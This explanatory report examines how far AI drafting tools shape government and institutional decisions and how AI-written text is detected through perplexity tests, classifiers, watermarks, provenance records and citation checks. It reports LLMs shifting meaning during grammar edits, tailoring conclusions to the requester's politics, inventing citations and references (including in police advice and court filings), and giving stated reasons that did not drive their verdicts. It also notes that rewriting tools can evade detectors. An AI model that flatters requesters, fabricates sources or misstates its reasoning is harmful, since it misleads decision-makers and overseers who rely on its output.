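# Measuring how far AI drafting tools shape institutional decisions

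## What would it mean for an AI drafting tool to shape a decision?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns the patterns of language from large amounts of text and then writes text in response to instructions. AI drafting tools are products built on these models: chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, assistants inside word processors, and in-house systems that governments and companies provide for their staff. People use them to write, complete, summarise or edit documents. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the tools have spread to offices that produce laws, judgments, policy advice and company reports, and researchers have begun to measure how much of that writing is machine-generated. Whether the tools also change what institutions decide is a separate and harder question.

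Suppose an official in a transport ministry has one afternoon to advise the minister about a rural bus service that loses money. The official asks an LLM for a two-page memo with three options, and it is ready in under a minute. The first option is to replace the fixed route with minibuses that passengers book by phone, the second is to cut the timetable, and the third is to raise the subsidy. The official corrects a figure, softens a sentence about the bus company and sends the memo to the minister, who reads it between meetings and picks the first option, the minibuses.

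The case is invented but ordinary. Between October 2025 and February 2026, over 221,000 British civil servants took part in AI training that covered "drafting advice and correspondence", according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 think-tank paper, describes a civil service in which officials edit LLM first drafts and sift long lists of LLM-generated options.

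### Four quantities

Use of the tool is the simplest thing to measure. Surveys or usage logs can count the people who opened it and the requests they typed. Redbox, a chatbot that the British government built for its officials, had over 6,000 users and 30,000 messages a week in summer 2025, according to *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, an interim study by AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Germany and Switzerland. Those figures don't show whether any text from Redbox ended up in a document.

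The AI-written share is the fraction of a collection that is AI-assisted, meaning that an LLM wrote or substantially rewrote the text, whether or not a person edited it afterwards. In the bus memo it is perhaps nine words in ten. For a whole collection, the share depends on whether we count documents or words. If each of a hundred memos has ten paragraphs of equal length and an LLM wrote one of them, the share is 100% by documents and 10% by words. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,000 newspaper articles through detection software and reported AI use in about 9% of them. The share of words is presumably lower, because 5.2% of the articles looked wholly AI-written and 3.9% looked mixed.

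Content change concerns which options, arguments and evidence appear in a document because of the tool, and which have dropped out. An official with fifteen years in rural transport might never have proposed minibuses, or might have added a plan to merge the route with the school bus. The amount of machine text is a poor guide here. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision, and had three LLMs revise the same first drafts from the same comments. The LLM revisions moved further in meaning than the students' revisions did, and in a shared direction, even when the instruction was to correct only the grammar. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". After a grammar edit, the essay held that America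 was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and reap their advantages. (The measure of meaning, a distance between numerical representations of sentences, also picks up some changes of style, so examples like this one carry part of the argument.)

Decision influence is the difference between the decision a minister makes with an AI draft and the one the minister would have made without it. Nobody can observe that second, counterfactual decision, so the difference is unknown for any single memo, but a researcher can estimate it across many. Suppose ministers pick the first option in 60% of cases with an AI-drafted memo and in 45% of cases with a human-written one. If the two groups of cases are otherwise alike, the AI drafts made ministers 15 percentage points more likely to pick the first option.

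We also need to specify what "without it" means. The official might have written the memo by hand, asked a colleague, or missed the deadline and left the minister to decide after a chat in the corridor, and the answer depends on which alternative we compare against. Chance also plays a part. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026), a guide for policymakers, explains that an LLM builds its text from word fragments, drawing each one from a set of probabilities, so the same request may produce different outputs, and a second attempt at the memo might have put the subsidy first.

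A resemblance between a decision and a chatbot's answer does little to prove that the chatbot shaped the decision. In April 2025 observers worked out the formula behind new American tariffs and noticed that several chatbots offered the same formula as a way to fix trade deficits. AlgorithmWatch uses the episode as an example of influence but concedes that nobody can prove it. Officials could have come up with such a crude formula themselves, in which case chatbots had no influence, even if someone had also asked one.

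Each of the four quantities can be high while the next is low, and a low one can precede a high one.

| Case | Use | AI-written share | Content change | Decision influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An aide asks a chatbot to comment on a speech and ignores the comments | Yes | None | None | None |
| An LLM writes the whole of a ceremonial speech | Yes | All of it | Little: the usual thanks and congratulations | None |
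| An LLM memo brings new arguments to a minister whose mind is made up | Yes | High | High | None |
| An official asks an LLM for options, then writes the memo by hand | Yes | None | High | Possibly high |
| The bus memo | Yes | High | Unknown without a memo to compare | Unknown |

The speech in the top row has a recent parallel. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026) reports that Downing Street said in November 2026 that an aide had asked ChatGPT for feedback on a draft before Prime Minister Andy Burnham spoke in Cardiff, and that nobody had used the suggestions. The only evidence that nobody used them is the government's word.

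Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, is closer to the official who writes by hand. He told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day structuring his thoughts with a chatbot, asking for two or three more ideas and repeating this four or five times. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had used no chatbots in his role as minister. Whatever he takes from those sessions reaches the ministry in his own words, so text analysis would not detect it.

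A British police case shows the difference between changing the content of advice and changing a decision. In October 2025 Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group barred fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The advice from West Midlands Police referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable repeatedly denied to parliament that the force had used AI, then acknowledged that Microsoft's Copilot had produced the reference. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports the case under a headline that attributes the ban to the error.

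The chief inspector of constabulary reached a different view in a preliminary review. The ban rested on oral briefings of 7 and 16 October, which were "not materially inaccurate" apart from one discrepancy, according to Police Professional's *‘Confirmation bias’ influenced WMP’s recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans*. The false statements were in a letter and a report that the force supplied on 10 and 24 October. A UK Parliament committee report dates the announcement of the ban to 16 October, so nothing sent on the 24th can have caused it. The inspector did think the written inaccuracies, which included exaggerations about the fans' conduct in Amsterdam, would have been in police commanders' minds when they chose their preferred option. Still, the nonexistent match was one of eight inaccuracies counted in Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026),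 and the ban would probably have come without it. Establishing even this much about one decision took an official inspection and about 200 documents, according to the inspector's letter, *Inspection of police forces contributions to safety advisory groups*.

### How a draft can matter

The clearest way a drafting tool could shape the decision in the bus memo is by selecting the options. The minister chose among three courses of action, and an unlisted fourth had almost no chance. In early 2025, the Institute for Government judged that the LLMs of the time tended towards "standard" answers and seldom suggested radical ones unless the user pushed for them. However good the list is, the minister's choice still depends on what is on it.

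Framing affects how the options that do appear are presented. The memo could present the minibuses as a modern service or as the end of the village bus. Much depends on the prompt, the instruction that the user types. *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) argues that the choice of prompt can shift which considerations look relevant and which trade-offs look acceptable. AlgorithmWatch tested this with requests that an official might write. When asked to help the office of a centre-left politician, an LLM judged that the evidence favoured strong AI regulation. When asked to help the office of a centre-right politician, it judged that the evidence favoured caution about regulation. It reported "medium" confidence both times. The two requests also voiced opposite worries, so the politicians' names alone may not explain the reversal. A cleaner test changed only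 the source of an argument for nuclear power. The LLM rated the argument's strength at 0.78 when the source was a university institute and at 0.58 when it was a foundation that opposes nuclear power. AlgorithmWatch did not find such shifts everywhere and did not try to count them.

In an earlier study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) found that about one in five LLM summaries differed in sentiment from its source, for instance by being neutral where the source was negative. They tested small or old models such as GPT-3.5, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

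A busy reader is less likely to notice an omission than a slanted phrase, because every remaining sentence can be true. The bus memo might leave out that many of the passengers are over eighty and do not book things by phone. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured the effect using company filings. An LLM cut 300 management reports from large American firms to about 4% of their length, and two other LLMs then judged whether each firm's outlook was good, neutral or bad. Judgments based on the summary differed from those based on the full report in 31.5% of cases. Because an LLM can judge the same text differently each time, the judging models also reread the full reports. That alone changed 7% of the judgments, so the summaries account for the difference between the two figures.

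The judgments changed partly because the summaries left out caveats. Facts that qualify a headline number, such as comparisons and offsetting bad news, made up 25% of the facts in the reports but 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues restored the missing qualifications, 37% of the changed judgments returned to the original, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of other facts. The experiment shows that a fluent summary can support a different conclusion from its source. Because the judges were models, it doesn't show how often a person would be misled. People do make decisions using such summaries. The Home Office uses an AI tool to summarise cases for every British asylum decision, and its experts checked 0.3% of the summaries from April to July, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the campaign group Open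 Rights Group.

Default wording matters wherever the text is itself the decision, as in a statute or a contract. If the draft provides for minibuses "where demand permits" and nobody deletes the phrase, the ministry has a new rule about who gets a bus. AlgorithmWatch quotes Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, as saying that an AI tool had offered astonishing suggestions for a pension bill, "even down to specific wording". He did not say whether any of them were used. Anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on a later judgment, may make people slower to change the default wording.

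AI text can enter an institution whose own staff never use the tools, through material from outsiders such as the filings a judge reads or the reports a ministry buys from consultants. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collects cases in which AI-made text or references slipped into official and quasi-official documents. Invented references can be detected by checking them, but AI use in scientific peer review is less visible. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis that attributed 21% of the reviews for a leading AI conference in 2026 to LLMs, in whole or in large part. In their own comparison, they found that those reviews gave scores a full point higher on average. The LLMs may not account for the whole difference, because reviewers who use them this way may already be more lenient or hurried.

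### The terms of measurement

A detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to be AI-assisted. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) stresses that outsiders can run one on public documents without anyone's permission. Atkinson and O'Bryan also warn that the results may reveal more about how a bureaucracy produces documents than about its senior policymakers.

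Testing a detector requires ground truth, meaning documents whose origin is known for certain. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, used British and Swedish parliamentary documents that predate the public release of ChatGPT, plus versions that LLMs wrote from summaries of those documents. A detector's false positive rate is the fraction of human-written texts it wrongly flags, and its sensitivity is the fraction of AI-assisted texts it correctly flags. Their detector's false positive rate was 6.2% for British paragraphs and 4.3% for Swedish ones. On whole documents, which give a detector more text to analyze, it wrongly flagged only one human-written text in each country's first test period.

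The share of a detector's flags that are wrong depends on how common AI-assisted text is, as well as on the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate. If 100 of 1,000 memos are AI-assisted, a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 80 of them and 9 of the others, so about one flag in ten is wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 are AI-assisted, the same detector flags 8 of them and about 10 of the others, so more than half of its flags are wrong. In both cases, it misses memos that officials wrote by hand from an AI's list of options, because those memos contain no AI text.

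### Why not simply ask?

Authors could make much of this work unnecessary by stating what AI tools they used, but few do and few are required to. Russell and colleagues read 200 newspaper articles that their detector had flagged and found that the author had disclosed AI use in seven; 186 of the 200 outlets had no public AI policy. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) cites a 2025 Springer Nature survey in which researchers admitted not disclosing about half of their LLM use. For early-career researchers, the figure was more than three quarters. Parliamentary guidelines recommend labels but do not require them, and Suvanto and colleagues found no disclosure in any text they examined. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) describes disclosure expectations as ambiguous for most kinds of writing.

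Disclosure policies do increase disclosure. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) examined two computer science conferences with such policies and found disclosure statements in 64% of the papers submitted to one and 40% of the papers in the other. Most statements were only a sentence or two long, and 95 submissions to the first conference contained the same statement word for word, which suggests that their authors copied it without describing their own work.

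Fourie and colleagues propose that disclosure should become more detailed as the LLM's role moves from expression to substance. Under that principle, correcting a comma would need little disclosure, but the bus memo would have to state, for the minister to read, that an LLM proposed the three options. Governments' AI registers lack this detail and are incomplete. American federal agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but Atkinson and O'Bryan note that the rule exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, and that auditors have found other agencies' inventories incomplete or inaccurate.

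## Can anyone tell whether a single document was drafted with AI?

When an author doesn't disclose AI use, the evidence has to come from the text or from records of how the author produced it. The best detectors now recognise most documents written entirely by an LLM, and they rarely flag human writing. They are much less reliable when a person and an LLM wrote the text together, and they can miss a new model's output until their developers update them.

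### Predictability

The oldest detectors measure how predictable a text is. An LLM assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. After "The minister thanked the committee for its", most of the probability falls on a few words such as "work" and "report". LLMs mostly pick likely words, and people pick unlikely ones more often.

Perplexity turns this into one number. If a text has N words and the model gave the i-th word the probability pᵢ, then

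perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A text's perplexity is 4 if every word had a probability of one in four, and 50 if every word had a probability of one in fifty. A simple detector flags any text whose perplexity falls below a cut-off. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three detectors in June 2026, the commercial detector GPTZero also uses burstiness, the variation in predictability across a text.

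Human text can have low perplexity too. "This Act may be cited as the Transport Act" is highly predictable because hundreds of statutes contain a similar sentence. An LLM's memo on an unusual subject, such as a ferry for goats, may have high perplexity because the subject is hard to predict without seeing the request.

A subtler test compares a passage with slightly altered copies of itself. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, had a second model replace a few short phrases at a time, then computed the log-probability of the original and of each copy. An LLM's passage is already near a peak of probability, so almost any change makes it less probable. Changes to human writing raise the probability in some copies and lower it in others. Suppose the bus memo has a log-probability of −900 and its copies average −930. The drop of 30 suggests that an LLM wrote it. A memo that the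 official wrote without AI might have a log-probability of −1,100, with copies averaging −1,105. The test measures curvature, which is how sharply the probability falls around the text. It works best when the log-probabilities come from the model that wrote the passage, but an outsider rarely knows which model that was.

Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, addressed the goat problem with two closely related models. One model supplies the text's perplexity. The pair together supply the cross-perplexity, which The Decoder describes as a measure of how one model's predictions look to the other. The score is a ratio:

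score = log perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

An unusual subject, such as goats in a memo, makes both the document's words and a model's own next words harder to predict. Dividing the first difficulty by the second largely cancels the effect of the subject, and a low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text.

These methods need no training on labelled examples, but they have become less reliable. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) took 4,000 abstracts that a scientific journal published between 2009 and 2018. They had 23 LLM versions reduce each abstract to its key points and expand those points into a new abstract, much as an official might turn notes into a memo. Four free detectors, including Binoculars and a faster successor to DetectGPT, missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites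 from every version.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

Most commercial detectors are classifiers, neural networks trained on large collections of human and AI text. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes the one that researchers now use most in this field. Emi and Spero's company, Pangram Labs, pairs each human text with an AI text of the same kind so that the network can't distinguish them by subject. The company then searches for human texts that the network wrongly flags and retrains it with those texts added to the training material. Atkinson and O'Bryan explain that the finished detector divides a document into windows, classifies each window and combines the results.

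A classifier can use any feature that separates AI text from human text, including favourite words. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often, although no single word is enough to establish whether a particular document was drafted with AI.

Sorting documents into human and AI makes little sense when most people use LLMs to revise. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which about two-thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT asked it to change text the user had supplied. If an LLM rephrases every sentence of an official's draft memo, no single word can be labeled as human or machine. The memo has no boundary between human and AI text, unlike one in which the official wrote the first page and the LLM wrote the second.

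EditLens therefore estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much an LLM changed a text. Thai and colleagues had LLMs edit human texts from before 2022 using 303 different instructions, and measured the distance between each original and its edited version. They then trained a model to predict that distance from the edited version alone. It sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for GPTZero and 73% for the version of Pangram available then. Among the stock commands in Grammarly, a writing assistant, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, and "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. When experts revised AI text by hand, the score fell in 89% of cases, by an average of 0.33. Pangram's own staff led this work, and the company has used the technology in its product since version 3.0, according to *Pangram 3.1* (Emi,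 Thai and colleagues, 2026).

Ordinary LLMs can now also tell whether a single document was drafted with AI. In May 2026 the magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written a story that was in contention for a prize, and was widely mocked for it. The author was cleared of misconduct, and the story won. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) argues that *Granta*'s method became workable within a few months. The researchers gave the best current models a single document and a fixed prompt, and the models matched the detector Pangram 4.1. One of the researchers works at Pangram.

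Unlike Pangram, an LLM gives written reasons for its verdict, but those reasons may not be what decided it. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes gave a date before 2022 as the reason a text must have been written by a person. When the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts changed, about as many as when they ran the same prompt a second time.

Desai and colleagues also tested whether a model can tell who came up with the ideas in a document, separately from who wrote the prose. Ordinary detectors miss cases where an official asks an LLM for options and then writes the memo by hand. The test used stories that people had written in their own words from an LLM's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI-made in 98% of the stories, Opus 5.5 in 64% and Gemini 4 Argon in 30%. A list of three options for a loss-making bus route gives a model much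 less to work with than a story's plot, characters and ending, and an experienced official might well produce the same list.

### How often detectors are wrong

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran one of the more careful independent tests of AI detectors. They collected 1,992 passages written by people before 2020, had four LLMs write a counterpart to each, and tested three commercial detectors and a free one on all the texts. A detector flags any text that scores above its threshold, so a higher threshold means fewer false flags but more missed AI text. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages, GPTZero flagged 0.7% and Originality.ai flagged 0.1%. Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages from one LLM, Claude Opus 4. The free detector flagged 95% of the human passages.

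Pangram also came first or tied for first in later tests. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) ranked it first of seven detectors, and *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human texts or on AI texts from three newer LLMs. However, Pangram's results vary a great deal with the kind of AI text.

| Test of Pangram | AI text in the test | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
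|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Counterparts to reviews, blogs, news, novels and résumés | 0 of 1,992 | 1.3–2.7%, depending on the LLM |
| Epoch AI | Passages from a short prompt | 0 of 495 | 0% |
| Epoch AI | Passages imitating a particular author | 0 of 495 | 10% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Rewritten scientific abstracts | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5–79.8%, depending on the LLM |
| Desai and colleagues | Fully AI-written texts from 24 collections | 0 of 9,687 | 3% |

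Both Epoch AI and Nakajima and Mizuno tested Pangram 3.3.2, so a difference in software can't explain why one found no misses and the other found up to four in five. The tasks and the models differed. A short prompt leaves almost everything to the LLM, while the rewritten abstracts kept the substance of a human text. AI-written scientific prose also seems inherently harder to detect. In Epoch AI's imitation test, Pangram missed 25% of the scientific passages but 1% of the fiction.

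Even good detectors give conflicting results on individual documents. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 newspaper articles that Pangram had flagged for AI use and 500 that it had classed as human. GPTZero classed 108 of the first group as human and flagged only 10 of the second.

### What makes detectors fail

Short texts contain less evidence of whether AI drafted them. Jabarian and Imas found that on passages of under 50 words, about the length of a one-sentence amendment to a bill, Pangram's false positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and Originality.ai returned no score for some passages.

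Lightly edited text is also a problem, because it is unclear whether it should count as AI-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) had an LLM refine abstracts from 2013–15. Pangram flagged none of the originals but 64% of the refined versions, and GPTZero flagged 38% of the refined versions. Many of those flags are false positives if only substantial rewriting counts as AI assistance, but they are correct under the definition used in some test collections, which count any text that has passed through an LLM as AI prose. Desai and colleagues note that the lightest edits in one such collection changed a median of 2% of the words. An institution that permits proofreading but not drafting would need to know which definition its detector follows.

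Detector accuracy on formal prose is a particular concern for studies of courts and ministries. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that researchers relied on a benchmark without any legal text to justify using Pangram on court filings. The objection is fair, and the corpus that Jabarian and Imas used has no statutes, judgments or policy memos. The evidence on false positives is somewhat reassuring. Atkinson and O'Bryan ran Pangram on 864 American and Chinese documents from 2021, including entries in the Federal Register, and scores were near zero for every source. Pew Research Center found that a free version of Pangram flagged 0.2–0.4% of American government webpages in 2021 and 2022, compared with about 1% of commercial ones, though the government samples were small. Together with the results on scientific writing, this suggests that formal prose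 causes Pangram to miss AI text more than to flag human writing. It is less clear how much AI text Pangram misses in legal documents, and text that must follow a set form may leave the writer too few choices for any detector to work with.

Detectors can fail suddenly when a new model is released. Nakajima and Mizuno trained their own detectors and set each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts. A detector trained on a given LLM version typically caught 99.9% of that version's rewrites. When they trained only on a company's earlier versions, detection stayed above 85% for most new releases but fell to 27% for GPT-5 and 4% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer. Detection fell most for models whose vocabulary differed most from that of their predecessors.

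Running all 23 specialised detectors together caught nearly all the AI rewrites, but it also flagged 12% of the human abstracts, because each detector added its own false flags. A single detector trained on all the versions kept false flags below 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Updating a detector can also weaken it on older text, which matters for a study of documents from several years. Detectors trained on OpenAI's three latest versions caught almost none of GPT-4's rewrites.

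Pangram retired the version in this test on 30 September 2026. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives the successor a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or one human text in about 24,000, and a miss rate of 0.34%. The company measured these rates itself and published them in July, before Muse-Glimmer came out.

Deliberately disguising AI text also works at least some of the time. Jabarian and Imas put their AI passages through a commercial rewriting tool. Pangram still caught nearly all the long ones, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, rewriting reduced detection to under 4%. Whether disguise works seems to depend on the tool and the text, and a clean result is weak evidence that an author with a reason to hide AI use didn't use it.

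### Writers working in a second language

The best-known criticism of AI detectors is that they wrongly flag writing by people working in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays, but hardly any essays by American eighth-graders. This is probably because detectors treat low perplexity, meaning predictable text, as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary choose more common words. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, so using AI made the essays less likely to be identified as AI-written.

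Those seven detectors date from early 2023, and later tests of newer ones have been more favourable. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment*, built detectors for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. Emi and Spero report the same for Pangram, although they were testing their own product. Neither result establishes that detectors are unbiased against an official in Brussels or Geneva who drafts in a third language. Desai and colleagues left non-English text out of their count of false positives because they suspected some of it had been machine-translated, so their near-zero rates apply only to English.

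### What a flag is worth

Suppose a ministry produces 10,000 documents a year and 2% of them, or 200, are AI-assisted. A detector with a sensitivity of 90% flags 180 of those. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 98 of the 9,800 human documents. Of 278 flags, 180 are right:

180 ÷ (180 + 98) = 65%

About one flag in three accuses someone who wrote the document unaided.

Suppose the ministry uses Pangram and it performs as it did on Muse-Glimmer's abstracts, catching 20% of AI text and flagging 0.02% of human text. It flags 40 AI-assisted documents and about 2 human ones, so a flag is right 95% of the time. (The 0.02% rate is imprecise because it rests on one false flag in 5,000. If the true rate is 0.11%, the top of Nakajima and Mizuno's confidence interval, a flag is right 79% of the time.) Of the 9,958 documents that pass, 160, or 1.6%, are AI-assisted. That is hardly lower than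 the 2% we started with, so passing is almost no evidence that a document was written without AI.

The calculation applies to each document separately, but investigators may be interested in a person. With a false positive rate of 1%, someone who writes 50 memos a year without AI has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once, if the errors are independent. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found the same effect among applicants who submit several essays. It also found that GPTZero's false positive rate rose tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts as AI and accepted low-confidence ones.

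Many detectors return a percentage, but its meaning depends on the detector. Some products score how likely it is that an LLM wrote the document, though Jabarian and Imas warn that each uses its own scale. Pangram reports the share of the text that it flags, so a document with 12 of its 25 equal windows flagged scores 48%. An EditLens score of 0.48 estimates how far an LLM moved the text away from an original that the software has never seen. One version of EditLens treats scores from 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited.

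Quite different documents can also get the same score. *MixDetect* (2026) multiplies the scope of the editing, or how much of the text the LLM touched, by its intensity. A memo scores 48% if an LLM edited 60% of it at an intensity of 0.8, or 96% of it at an intensity of 0.5. In the first case the official may have written two pages in five alone, while in the second the LLM edited nearly everything, but more lightly. The score doesn't show who thought of the minibuses in either case. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* treats a score of 0.2 or more as a meaningful sign of AI, but cautions against reading the result for any single page as conclusive.

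### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model's provider adds while the model is writing. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known design in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before each word, the software uses the previous word and a secret key to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then slightly raises the scores of the green words. The model therefore picks green words more often than chance when several words would do, but the boost is too small to matter when only one word fits. Because the lists change at every step, a reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green words.

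If a text has T words, of which G are green, and the green list contains a fraction γ of the vocabulary, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The z-score measures how many standard deviations the count of green words lies above what chance would produce. If the green list holds half the vocabulary, a 200-word human text would contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of 7.1. If 200 words of the bus memo contain 140, z is 5.7, and fewer than one human text in 100 million would score that high. No classifier can offer such a guarantee, because its false positive rate has to be estimated from a sample of human writing, while this one follows from the mathematics.

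The evidence weakens quickly as the text gets shorter. With 14 green words out of 20, the proportion is the same but z is only 1.8, and about one human text in 17 would score at least as high. Editing also weakens the evidence. If the official replaces half of the 200 words, the green count falls to about 120 and z to 2.8, which a few human texts in a thousand would reach. Formulaic prose has a similar effect, since a model that has to write "This Act may be cited as" has no green alternatives.

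*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermarking system that Google has used in its Gemini chatbot. The model draws candidate words according to its usual probabilities, and random functions that depend on a secret key give each candidate a series of scores. A tournament then compares the candidates in pairs, advancing the higher scorer each round, and the winner goes into the text. A detector with the key recomputes the scores and checks whether their average is higher than expected by chance. In a trial on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally.

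Both designs need the provider's cooperation, because the provider holds the key and controls how the model picks its words. A court or a newspaper can't add a watermark to a document afterwards, and can't check for one unless the provider offers a tool. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer with the watermark switched off. A strong watermark is therefore good evidence that a particular company's model produced the words, but the lack of one doesn't show that a person wrote them.

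### Records of how a document was made

A provenance record lists the programs that created or changed a file, so readers don't have to guess from its style. The record is attached to the file as signed metadata. The program that writes it computes a digital fingerprint of the content and signs it with a secret key, so if the content is changed later, it no longer matches the signature. This works while the file stays intact, but if an official copies a memo's text into an email, the record isn't copied with it.

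A version history shows how a document grew. If 900 words appeared in one second, somebody pasted them in, and the history also shows how many of those words the official later changed. It doesn't show whether the pasted text came from a chatbot or from the official's own notes. If an official retypes a chatbot's answer, the history looks like that of ordinary writing.

Prompt logs are the most informative evidence because they contain both the request and the reply. Unlike a detector, they would let an investigator see whether the official asked for three options or supplied them, and compare the LLM's draft with the final memo line by line. However, logs exist only where someone keeps them, and an official who uses a personal phone leaves no log on the institution's systems. Logs can also be hard to obtain, as AlgorithmWatch found with the German digital minister's prompts.

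### Invented citations

Careless users sometimes leave evidence of AI use that a reader can interpret without software. A reference to a football match that never took place exposed West Midlands Police's use of Copilot, and in court filings the usual giveaway is a precedent that doesn't exist. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified over 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number grows every year. It sorts the errors into five types: cases that don't exist, names that belong to a different case, wrong page numbers, altered quotations, and real cases that don't support the point.

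Some citation errors point to AI more strongly than others. People have always got page numbers wrong and misquoted judgments, and an automated checker run by Liu and colleagues also found citation errors in briefs written before LLMs. Wholly invented cases were rare before LLMs, although one American court discussed a made-up citation in 2009. Automated checking is unreliable. The best system Liu and colleagues tested, which used GPT-5, found 84% of the errors they had planted, but its combined accuracy score implies that more than half of its flags were wrong.

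The absence of invented citations is weak evidence that a document was drafted without AI. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting tasks and checked the more than 8,000 citations they produced. Around 25% were false for early models, 1.2% for the best version of GPT-4o and 6.6% for GPT-5.1. If the errors are independent, a brief with ten citations from GPT-5.1 has about an even chance of containing no false ones, and with the best GPT-4o the chance is 88%. A lawyer who looks up every citation and corrects the false ones before filing leaves no such evidence, however much of the brief the LLM wrote.

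## How is the AI-written share of thousands of documents estimated?

Neither a detector nor a reader may be able to recognise an AI draft that an official has edited carefully. Ten thousand such memos are easier to assess than one, because slight patterns in wording are easier to detect across a large collection. Researchers can estimate the AI-written share without knowing which memos contain AI text.

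Suppose the word "crucial" appears in 10% of the memos that a ministry's officials write alone and in 20% of AI-written ones. This year it appears in 1,300 of 10,000 memos, or 13%. We would expect 13% if 30% of the memos were AI-written, since the human-written memos would contribute 7 percentage points and the AI-written ones 6. With this many memos, chance would rarely shift the 30% estimate by more than seven percentage points. But the word is nearly useless for judging a single memo, because the chance that a memo is AI-written is 46% if it contains "crucial" and 28% if it doesn't.

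In symbols, let q be the observed frequency of the word, h its frequency in human text, m its frequency in machine text and α the AI-written share. Then

q = (1 − α)h + αm

and solving for α gives

α = (q − h) ÷ (m − h)

Most methods in this field are different ways of finding h and m. A bigger collection reduces the error from chance but doesn't correct a wrong h or m. If the officials' LLM puts "crucial" in 16% of its memos and the true AI-written share is 50%, a researcher who assumed the LLM's rate was 20% would estimate a share of 30%, even from a million memos.

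### Learning both frequencies from examples

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) describes the best-known way to find both frequencies, which Weixin Liang developed with colleagues at Stanford. They took peer reviews that scientists had written for AI conferences before ChatGPT, had an LLM write reviews of the same kind, and counted how often each adjective appeared in the sentences of each set.

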